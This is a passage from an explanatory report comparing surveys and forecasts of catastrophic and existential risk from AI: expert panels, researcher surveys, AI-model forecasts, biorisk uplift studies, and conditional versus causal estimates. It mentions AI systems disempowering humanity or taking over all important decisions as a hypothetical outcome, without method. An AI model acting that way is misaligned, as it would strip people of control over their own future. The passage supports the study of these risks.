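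These differences are hard to settle with evidence, and much of the evidence that would help will not exist by 2030. The two sides also wanted different evidence. The questions that mattered most to the worried group were usually about whether researchers could make AI pursue the goals they intend, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power.

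### Newer and larger surveys

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four rounds since 2016. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts randomly gave respondents different versions of the question about extinction, including one that asked only about the next hundred years. The median answer to each of the three versions was either 5% or 10%.

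AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. These answers predate the AI break-ins of 2026 and all the models involved in them.

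In a much smaller survey in February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The published summary of the question does not specify a cause, so these are best read as estimates of total existential risk, from AI and other causes.

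The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked about separate kinds of harm. Its 272 experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each of the 24 risks they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

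The experts' highest average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. These categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both. Both figures assume that governments and companies take no new measures. With pragmatic measures, the number of risks above 10% would fall from 18 to five, and the probability for dangerous capabilities would fall to 12%. The study described those measures in a single sentence, so experts may have imagined different policies.

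The experts broadly agreed that harm would be substantial. However, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe after the rounds of feedback, especially for risks with no historical record.

### Different outcomes behind similar words

The table shows how much the outcomes in these surveys differ.

| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
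|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.13% |
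| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause named | 2100 | 25% |
| 2023 project, worried experts | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| 2023 project, sceptics | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |

The experts' 62% is the easiest figure to misread, because it covers events as small as an accident with 50 deaths, which would contribute almost nothing to the risk of a global catastrophe. The same experts gave at most a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. For the smaller event, superforecasters on the panel gave 70% and the public gave 35%. Assuming it happens by 2050, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, or roughly 16% overall. They thought the most likely causes were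 errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

The Delphi study's money threshold has a similar effect. Its researchers first set the lower limit for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even the higher limit is not far above existing losses. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would total a little over $100 billion. AI causes only some of this crime, but an expert who added up losses over the whole period could reach the threshold without imagining a single disaster.

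The study contrasts its results with those of forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% using a threshold of about 800 million deaths instead of one million.

The AI Impacts survey also counts disempowerment, while the 2022 tournament does not. Suppose a researcher saw a 10% chance that AI systems would take over all important decisions while keeping humans alive and comfortable, and no chance that AI would cause mass deaths. That researcher could consistently answer 10% in the survey and 0% in the tournament. The takeover would not count as a catastrophe under the definition used here, which requires the death of a tenth of humanity. The AI Impacts figure is therefore not an estimate of AI-related catastrophic risk in this sense, although people often quote it as one.

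### Who takes part

Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Of those who answered one of the extinction questions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from about 5%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower probability, to about 95%, if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone are not enough to determine where in that range the true share falls.

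People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. In the Delphi study, some experts nominated themselves or were referred by colleagues, and they rated only the risks in their own areas, which may especially concern them. The safety leaders are even more self-selected, since many people enter AI safety because they think the danger is great. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

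An extreme case is a set of interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research, the non-profit behind them, found interviewees through its own contacts and openly says they are not representative. Their estimates, which include 50% from Geoffrey Irving and at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how common that worry is.

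Selection can also lower an estimate. Superforecasters earn their title on short-range questions, and expecting little change is a good strategy for most of those. Selecting them may therefore favour people who expect continuity, even if AI is about to cause a sharp change. The AI Impacts sample probably has too few people from leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to build the sample. It is unclear whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

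### Wording and anchors

Small changes in a question can greatly affect the answers of people who have not thought about the subject before. In a test connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of existential risk depended mostly on the wording. It was 5% with one wording and about 1 in 15 million with another, which is 750,000 times lower. The wordings showed different example probabilities, and one asked for odds while the other asked for a percentage, so the test cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

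Experts have thought about AI much more, but their estimates may also stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction was 3%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others did not want to go above 10%, which already counted as pessimistic.

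AI researchers' forecasts are also sensitive to wording. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098. The definitions are not identical, but that alone is hard to accept as an explanation for a 56-year gap.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its questions about extinction. AI Impacts points to two checks: its different versions of the question, and a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes" that it asked every respondent. These show that the result does not depend on one phrase, but they don't show what researchers would bring up unprompted. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk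 as their main concern when asked an open question. The results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about false information.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Researchers who answered the same question in 2023 disagreed far more, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data. Their close agreement therefore adds almost no evidence about the risk itself. Agreement among people who have all read the same few estimates should also count for somewhat less.

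### The choice of average

The researchers' answers in that 2023 survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities, and the median does not depend on how high those were.

Suppose five forecasters answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.2%. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 3.1%. If the most worried forecaster changes their answer from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 21.2%, the geometric mean rises only to 3.4%, and the median stays the same.

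The mean is the correct probability to use if you think one of the five is right but have no idea which. But if you think very high answers usually come from people who misunderstood the question, the median is safer. The Delphi study reports means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which is another reason the Delphi figures look so high next to the others.

A median can also exaggerate a change in opinion. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median for AI researchers doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. In 2024, 51% of 1,489 respondents answered at least 10%. If about fifteen of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

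### From a level of risk to a net effect

Most of these surveys ask how likely AI is to cause a disaster, but not how much it might reduce other risks. The superforecasters of 2022 also put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, but that estimate already includes any effect they expected AI to have on nuclear war, and nobody asked them what it would be without AI. If the risk without AI were 4%, AI would have to cut it to about 1.9% to offset the 2.13% that they expected AI to add. Even eliminating the nuclear risk would offset only a third of the AI experts' 12%.

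Survey answers suggest that some AI researchers who give a high estimate of AI risk still do not favour slowing AI down. In the 2024 survey, 34% would be most optimistic about the future if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29% if it kept its present pace and 34% if it slowed down. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, at least one in seven must have given that estimate without favouring a slower pace, provided that the same kinds of people answered both questions. They may think that AI prevents other disasters, that its ordinary benefits are worth the danger, or that a slower pace would not make it safer. Only the first of these is a view about total catastrophic risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing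 or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but this result does not show how they think other risks would change.

Comparing surveys from different years doesn't isolate the effect of AI capability on risk estimates. AI became more capable between surveys, but people can also change their estimates because of news coverage, new arguments or new laws, and each survey reaches different respondents. Greater capability can even lower an estimate, as it did for the worried experts who were reassured by the public reaction to GPT-4.

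A better survey would ask each person how much risk AI adds and how much it removes. Researchers would then have to calculate the difference between each person's two answers before taking a median. Beard and colleagues warn that combining medians from separate questions can give a very different result from the group's median answer to the combined question. It can even change whether AI appears to raise or lower total risk.

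| Invented example | Risk AI adds | Risk AI removes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 point | 3 points | −2 points |
| Expert 2 | 4 points | 5 points | −1 point |
| Expert 3 | 10 points | 1 point | +9 points |
| Median of each column | 4 points | 3 points | −1 point |

Two of the three experts think that AI lowers total risk, yet the median risk added minus the median risk removed is an increase of 1 point. The means are consistent, with 5 points added, 3 removed and a net increase of 2, but that increase depends entirely on the third expert.

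## Forecasts that assume faster or slower AI progress

Researchers can ask people to estimate total catastrophic risk twice, once assuming that AI progresses rapidly and once assuming that it progresses slowly, and compare the answers. These answers are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities given on the assumption that something else happens. Researchers do not have to ask separately about the risk AI adds and the risk it removes, because a respondent who expects AI to cause accidents and also to prevent pandemics can account for both in each number. Such forecasts are the closest anyone has come to directly estimating whether more capable AI raises or lowers total catastrophic risk.

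### Two versions of 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute did most of this in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It used the two scenarios described earlier, in which AI by 2030 either is only a capable assistant or matches the best humans, and the same catastrophe threshold of a tenth of humanity.

The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The gap between the scenarios is about one percentage point by 2030, four by 2050 and eight by 2100. The scenarios only specify what AI can do in 2030, and a slow world might reach the same abilities as the rapid one in 2050. If slow progress only delayed the same risk, the gap would eventually shrink. Since the gap keeps widening through 2100, the experts seem to think that the slow world will stay behind for most of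 the century, or that it will be safer when it catches up. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the previous wave, in which the panel forecast when the rapid scenario would arrive.

The most important comparison is between total risk under rapid and slow progress. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The Institute's summary of the wave has no matching figure for slow progress, but we can estimate one from AI's share of total risk, which the Institute calculated for each respondent. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. If the 2% AI-related risk under slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%.

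| By 2100, median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of total risk | about 30% | 67% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | about 7% (calculated) | 15% |
| Any cause minus AI-related | about 5 points | 5 points |

On these figures, rapid progress roughly doubles total risk and doesn't reduce other risks, though the last row is too rough to rule out a small reduction. If AI's share under slow progress were 25% instead of 30%, the total would be 8% and other causes would account for six percentage points, which rapid progress would reduce to five. But even if rapid progress eliminated nuclear war, natural pandemics and every other non-AI catastrophe, total risk would still be higher, at 10% from AI alone compared with 7% from all causes under slow progress.

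### Dividing one median by another

The 7% is the weak point of the calculation, because the expert with the median AI estimate may not be the one with the median share. An example with three invented forecasters shows how far off the calculation can be.

| Invented forecaster, slow progress | AI-related | Any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 2% | 30% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 16% | 62.5% |
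| Median of each column | 2% | 16% | 30% |

The medians for AI-related risk and AI's share match the panel's, so dividing one by the other again gives about 7%. But the median total is 16%, higher than the panel's 15% under rapid progress. The two published medians alone therefore cannot prove that the panel expects rapid progress to raise total risk.

Two checks make the 7% more believable. First, the same division gives 14.9% for rapid progress (10% divided by 67%), close to the known total of 15%. Second, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts who answered a version of the any-cause question without assuming any rate of progress gave 10% by 2100. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is the average of their estimates for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Someone who says 15% for rapid progress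 and 10% overall must therefore think the risk without rapid progress is below 10%. If they gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, their average estimate for the other scenarios would be about 8.3%.

Medians don't have to follow this rule, just as the ratio of two medians doesn't have to equal the median ratio. Still, both checks suggest a rise in total risk, and it would take an unusual pattern of answers for the median expert to see none. The Institute could settle the matter by publishing the slow-progress total or, better, the median of each respondent's difference between the two scenarios.

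Experts disagreed about which risks to count as AI-related. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought that the main non-AI dangers remain substantial in their own right. This disagreement affects the split in the table but not the totals, as does the question of how to classify a nuclear war that an AI arms race helps to cause.

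### Four AI models as the panel

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a regularly updated dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single measure of general capability, with at most one model from each family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

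AIRO defines a catastrophe in nearly the same way as the panel, as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, and counts it as AI-related if AI was the proximate cause. AIRO also covers smaller harms, such as epidemics and cyber incidents, but either deaths or economic damage can meet their thresholds. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so those forecasts don't cover deaths alone.

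Among forecasts that assumed no particular rate of AI progress, the models' forecasts from 10 September were more pessimistic than the human experts' forecasts from the spring.

| Deadline | AI-related: models | AI-related: experts | Any cause: models | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Almost all of the difference between the models' and the experts' forecasts for 2050 is about AI. Subtracting the AI-related figure from the total leaves 2.5 points for the models and 2.2 for the experts. The models' forecasts of AI-related catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. With only four forecasters, replacing one can move the median a lot, and the Institute will have to replace them as newer models top the index. The headline figure could then change even if the danger has not. Harford quotes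 the same 8.5% as at launch for catastrophe from any cause by 2050, but less than 5% for AI-related catastrophe, for which the launch figure was 6%. The Institute shows each model's forecast separately, which helps readers tell whether a model's forecast has changed or a model has been replaced.

AIRO comes closer than the human panel to linking risk to a measured level of capability. Each model first predicts the highest ECI score that any AI will have six months later. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming a score above or below its median prediction. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed its own 75th-percentile score, which by its own forecast had a 25% chance of being exceeded, the group's estimate of the risk of AI-related catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

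The unconditional estimate for 2030 was 0.47%, so the factor would raise it to about 0.67%, an increase of 0.2 percentage points. Comparing a high score with a low one would probably show a larger gap, because the models' unconditional forecast already includes some chance of a high score.

The Institute's launch announcement gives this factor only for AI-related catastrophe, but the net effect depends on catastrophe from any cause. The models forecast a total risk of 1.1% by 2030, of which 0.63 points are not AI-related. To cancel the increase in AI-related risk, those other risks would have to fall by 0.2 points, or almost a third, within about four years. It is hard to believe they would fall that much merely because the best model scored somewhat higher than expected, but the models should still forecast the change in total risk directly.

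### One hazard, with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a single hazard. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then revised their estimates under 13 scenarios about what language models could do.

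The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% without any assumption about AI, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If these rates stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% and 14%, respectively.

The question covers every human-caused epidemic, whether or not AI played a part, so an expert who thought AI would also speed up vaccines or catch outbreaks earlier could have lowered their estimate. The estimate for this hazard is therefore already a net one. However, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

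The study also shows how much the estimated risk depends on how people respond to a new AI ability. In one scenario, AI lets half of non-experts make a live influenza virus, and the median estimate is 1.25% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two measures that together would lower it to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against attempts to get round their safeguards, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

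Isolating the effect of AI capability requires comparing risks with and without AI under the same safeguards. The 0.4% risk for AI with safeguards is only 0.1 points above the original 0.3%, but this difference understates AI's contribution because compulsory screening would also stop some people who don't use AI. If screening alone cut the original risk to 0.2%, AI would add 0.2 points in a world with screening.

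Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. Williams and colleagues then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. The 1.5% estimate assumed that AI had reached this level, so a consistent expert who learned of the result would raise their estimate to around 1.5%, unless they had other new evidence.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey, however, in which a different set of forecasters again gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. That survey began no earlier than August 2025, months after o3's result. The new forecasters may not have known about o3, or may have been less worried to begin with. Or the original experts may have treated an early success on the virology test as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than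 they had thought. Their 1.5% would then include the risk from other unexpected advances as well as the one the test measured.

### Benefits under the same scenarios

The panel's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute again asked for forecasts under slow and rapid progress, and the median expert expected large gains in health. The table shows these health forecasts beside a cybercrime forecast from the ninth wave.

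| Outcome, median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Each row compares totals, so it includes both what AI makes worse and what it makes better. The experts expect the harm from these diseases to fall and the harm from cybercrime to rise. Some of the rise in cybercrime may come from a richer economy with more to steal. Under rapid progress, the same experts expect growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year by 2050, compared with about 2% recently.

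In this wave, the panel did not compare the risk of nuclear war or natural pandemics with and without rapid AI progress, so its results provide almost no evidence about how much AI could lower catastrophic risk. Better health might reduce pandemic risk indirectly. Many forecasters blamed deaths from the three diseases on poverty and inadequate health systems, and those systems would also have to detect and contain a new pandemic. But the median expert expected growth in developing economies to stay close to 6% even under rapid progress, so the countries with the weakest health systems may gain the least.

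The same kind of expert expects Americans to live to 95 under rapid progress and gives a 15% chance of a global catastrophe. These forecasts are compatible because a median forecast of life expectancy describes the middle of the range of possible futures, and a disaster in 15% of those futures barely changes the median. For the same reason, we cannot subtract the extra ten years of life from the risk.

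### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Even if the panel's forecasts are correct, and total risk is 7% in worlds with slow AI progress and 15% in worlds with rapid progress, speeding AI up wouldn't necessarily raise the risk by eight percentage points. Worlds with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or fiercer rivalry between countries, and those conditions could be dangerous in themselves.

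The blog Astral Codex Ten uses an election to explain the problem. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 thinks the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The reason may be that a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. The forecast would be correct, but it would not show that a Democratic victory hurts the economy.

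The same thing can happen with AI. In this invented example, major powers are intense rivals in half of all possible worlds. Rivalry makes governments speed up AI development and also makes war more likely.

| Invented example | Share of worlds | Chance of rapid progress | Total risk if slow | Total risk if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | 50% | 80% | 18% | 16% |
| Little rivalry | 50% | 20% | 6% | 4% |

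In both kinds of world, rapid progress lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 80% of the worlds with rapid progress have intense rivalry, so their average risk is 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 4% = 13.6%. Only 20% of the worlds with slow progress have intense rivalry, so their average risk is 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 6% = 8.4%. A perfect conditional forecast would therefore show total risk 5.2 points higher under rapid progress, even though rapid progress makes every world safer. Statisticians would call rivalry a confounder here.

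A causal estimate uses the same mix of worlds on both sides:

risk if progress were rapid everywhere = 0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 4% = 10%

risk if progress were slow everywhere = 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 6% = 12%

Confounding moved the comparison by 7.2 points, from a fall of 2 to a rise of 5.2. An error that large would explain most of the panel's implied rise of about eight points, but producing it took the strong assumptions that rivalry makes rapid progress four times as likely and catastrophe at least three times as likely. In their written reasons, the experts also argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which suggests that at least part of the rise is causal. The Institute claims only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

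Confounding can also make rapid progress look safer than it is. A war that destroyed the factories that make advanced chips would slow AI progress, and might also turn nuclear. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity in 2028 would slow it too. Both disasters would count towards the risk under slow progress, even though slow progress didn't cause them. Nobody knows which kind of confounding is larger in the panel's answers.

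Weak regulation is harder to classify. If it allows companies to move faster, it is a confounder like rivalry, but governments may also regulate because AI has advanced quickly. The median expert in the ninth wave gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that had already been released. A restriction caused by rapid progress is part of that progress's effect, and a forecaster who assumes the same rules in both scenarios would leave it out.

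A causal question also has to specify what makes AI progress faster. Cheaper chips, a government subsidy and a decision to skip safety tests could all lead to the same ECI score in 2030, but probably not to the same risk. Abaluck (2026) faces this difficulty in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, which proposes that AI models with access to companies' internal records forecast disasters for regulators. He agrees that decision-makers would ideally know how each possible rule would change the probability of disaster. But the answer would depend heavily on the rule's details, so he settles for conditional forecasts, which can indicate that some action is needed but not which one.

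His example of a well-specified forecast is much narrower than the panel's scenarios. In it, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 through its general programming interface before June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and within about a year a biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide. Access to the model must have been a substantial contributing factor. That last condition is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a release is dangerous. A forecast of AI's net effect would have to drop it, because counting only the incidents that GPT-7 contributed to would miss any epidemic it helped to prevent.

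### Turning conditions into causes

Forecasters could get closer to a causal estimate by putting the suspected confounders into the question. They would forecast the risk under rapid progress with intense rivalry, under rapid progress with little rivalry, and so on, then average the answers as in the invented example. The Institute's researchers described this approach to Astral Codex Ten. Ten factors that are each present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but which an AI model could easily handle. At least one company already does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

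The method corrects only for the factors somebody thought to include. It can also correct too much. If rapid progress leads to new safety laws, for example, holding those laws fixed removes a real benefit of rapid progress from the estimate.

There is less evidence about how well people and AI models forecast under an assumed pace of AI progress than about how well they make ordinary forecasts. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. By the end of 2030 we will know whether progress was slow, rapid or something in between, and the forecasts for the other scenarios will never be tested. Prediction markets have the same problem, because they have to refund bets when the condition fails. They also cannot pay out on a causal claim, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

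A randomised trial avoids this problem because both conditions happen at once, to comparable groups. The laboratory trial with novices is therefore a rare test of causal forecasts about AI. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the share of novices who finished the core tasks. In the trial, about 6% of all novices finished them, with no clear difference between those with and without AI.

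Superforecasters predicted that 8% of novices would finish without AI and 16% with it, and virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The virologists' forecasts of the two success rates were the furthest off, but they were arguably the closest on the effect of AI, at least as a ratio, because they expected it to raise success by only a third while the superforecasters expected it to double. All three groups are small, and the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so these results are weak evidence of which group forecasts better. They do show that a group can misjudge how many people will succeed and still predict fairly well how much AI will help.

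The forecasters also estimated the risk of an epidemic, assuming that, in a repeat of the trial with newer models, 25% of novices would succeed with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7% under that assumption, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success rate thus roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

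Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the real results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Lowering the estimate is a sensible response to finding AI less helpful than expected, but nobody can check whether either number is right. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed considerably after people saw the results and one another's forecasts.

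AI models now rival superforecasters on ordinary questions. However, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Institute found about a year before AIRO that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the conditions. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and think models are still behind the best superforecasters. They are preparing a benchmark to measure the gap.

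They also observe that a model told to assume very fast AI progress tends to raise its estimates for all AI-related questions without working out what would follow. If the four models did the same when assuming a higher ECI score, AIRO's factor of 1.42 reflects an association between "more AI" and "more AI risk" and little reasoning about the world. One way to test this would be to ask the models about protective outcomes as well, such as how quickly a new vaccine reaches most of the world. If assuming a higher score also changed those forecasts in a sensible way, the factor would deserve more trust.

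For causal questions, the Institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations over thousands of simulated years. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times, so they know the true effect of the change and can compare it with a model's forecast. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the researchers hope that the difference in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in both, which they have not yet shown.

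## Adding the two sides into one figure

In a conditional forecast, forecasters weigh AI's harms against its benefits in their heads. The alternative is to estimate the two sides separately and combine them with a formula that anyone can check. Philosophers and economists have built several such formulas. Some imply that faster progress lowers total risk, and others imply that it raises it. The difference depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

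### Why harms and benefits don't simply add up

Suppose engineered pathogens carried a 1% risk of catastrophe before AI, and AI raises this to 3% by helping attackers. An analyst who lists AI misuse at 2% and engineered pandemics at 3% gets a total of 5% instead of the correct 3%, because both entries include the pathogens that AI helped design.

Harms and benefits also interact, so separate estimates can each be correct and still add up to the wrong total. Suppose AI triples the risk from engineered pathogens, from 1% to 3%, but also speeds up vaccines enough to halve the risk from each one. A team that measures the vaccines' benefit against the original 1% would credit AI with removing 0.5 points, which makes the net increase look like 1.5 points. But the vaccines also work against the pathogens that AI helped to make, so they cut the risk from 3% to 1.5%, and the real increase is 0.5 points.

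Benefits can overlap too. Suppose faster vaccines would stop 40% of pandemics and earlier warnings would stop 30%. Together they would stop 58% if they work independently, but just 40% if the warnings would stop only pandemics that the vaccines would stop anyway.

Correlated hazards cause a similar problem. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* combines three of Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk this century into a total of about 8%. The estimates are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 for two groups of other human-made dangers. The total assumes that these risks are independent, as in the two-source formula. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 3.3% to 8.7%. McAleese also points out that hazards can be correlated, since a war between major powers could raise the risk from AI by making cooperation harder.

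The units often differ as well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer that postpones new capabilities to do safety research. Under one policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not convert these figures to a common unit. An estimate of total catastrophic risk avoids the conversion by counting only probabilities, but it leaves out most of what people would gain or lose.

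### Background risk and transition risk

Some risks build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, as when every year with nuclear weapons brings another chance of nuclear war. Others come with a single event, such as switching on the first AI system that far surpasses human abilities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first kind state risks and the second kind step risks. Ord later called the second kind transition risks. Background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than AI, consists mostly of state risks.

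If the transition to advanced AI carries a large risk but the AI would protect people from other dangers afterwards, delaying it gives researchers more time to make the transition safer but leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer.

McAleese puts rough numbers on both sides. He guesses that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters add up to about 0.003% a year. By these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

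The comparison is much closer once other new technologies are included, because their combined risk of 8% is nearly as large as Ord's 10% for AI. If AI arrived first and removed those dangers, the world would face only AI's 10% risk. If AI arrived after them, the delay would have to cut its risk to about 1.7% to compensate. McAleese notes that rushing to get AI first would also leave less time for safety research. He prefers to slow down the other dangerous technologies, which changes the order without rushing AI.

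The one-point-a-year figure is the weakest part of his argument. It assumes that more researchers and more relevant systems to study will offset diminishing returns to research. But going from 50% to 49% removes a fiftieth of the risk, while going from 2% to 1% removes half, and there is no reason to expect both to take a year.

### The break-even point

A simpler case shows what has to be known. Assume that advanced AI carries a 10% transition risk and, if that goes well, removes all background risk. Launching it now gives a total risk of 10%. With a background risk of *r* a year, a delay of *T* years and a transition risk of *q* at the end of the delay,

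total = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ × (1 − *q*)

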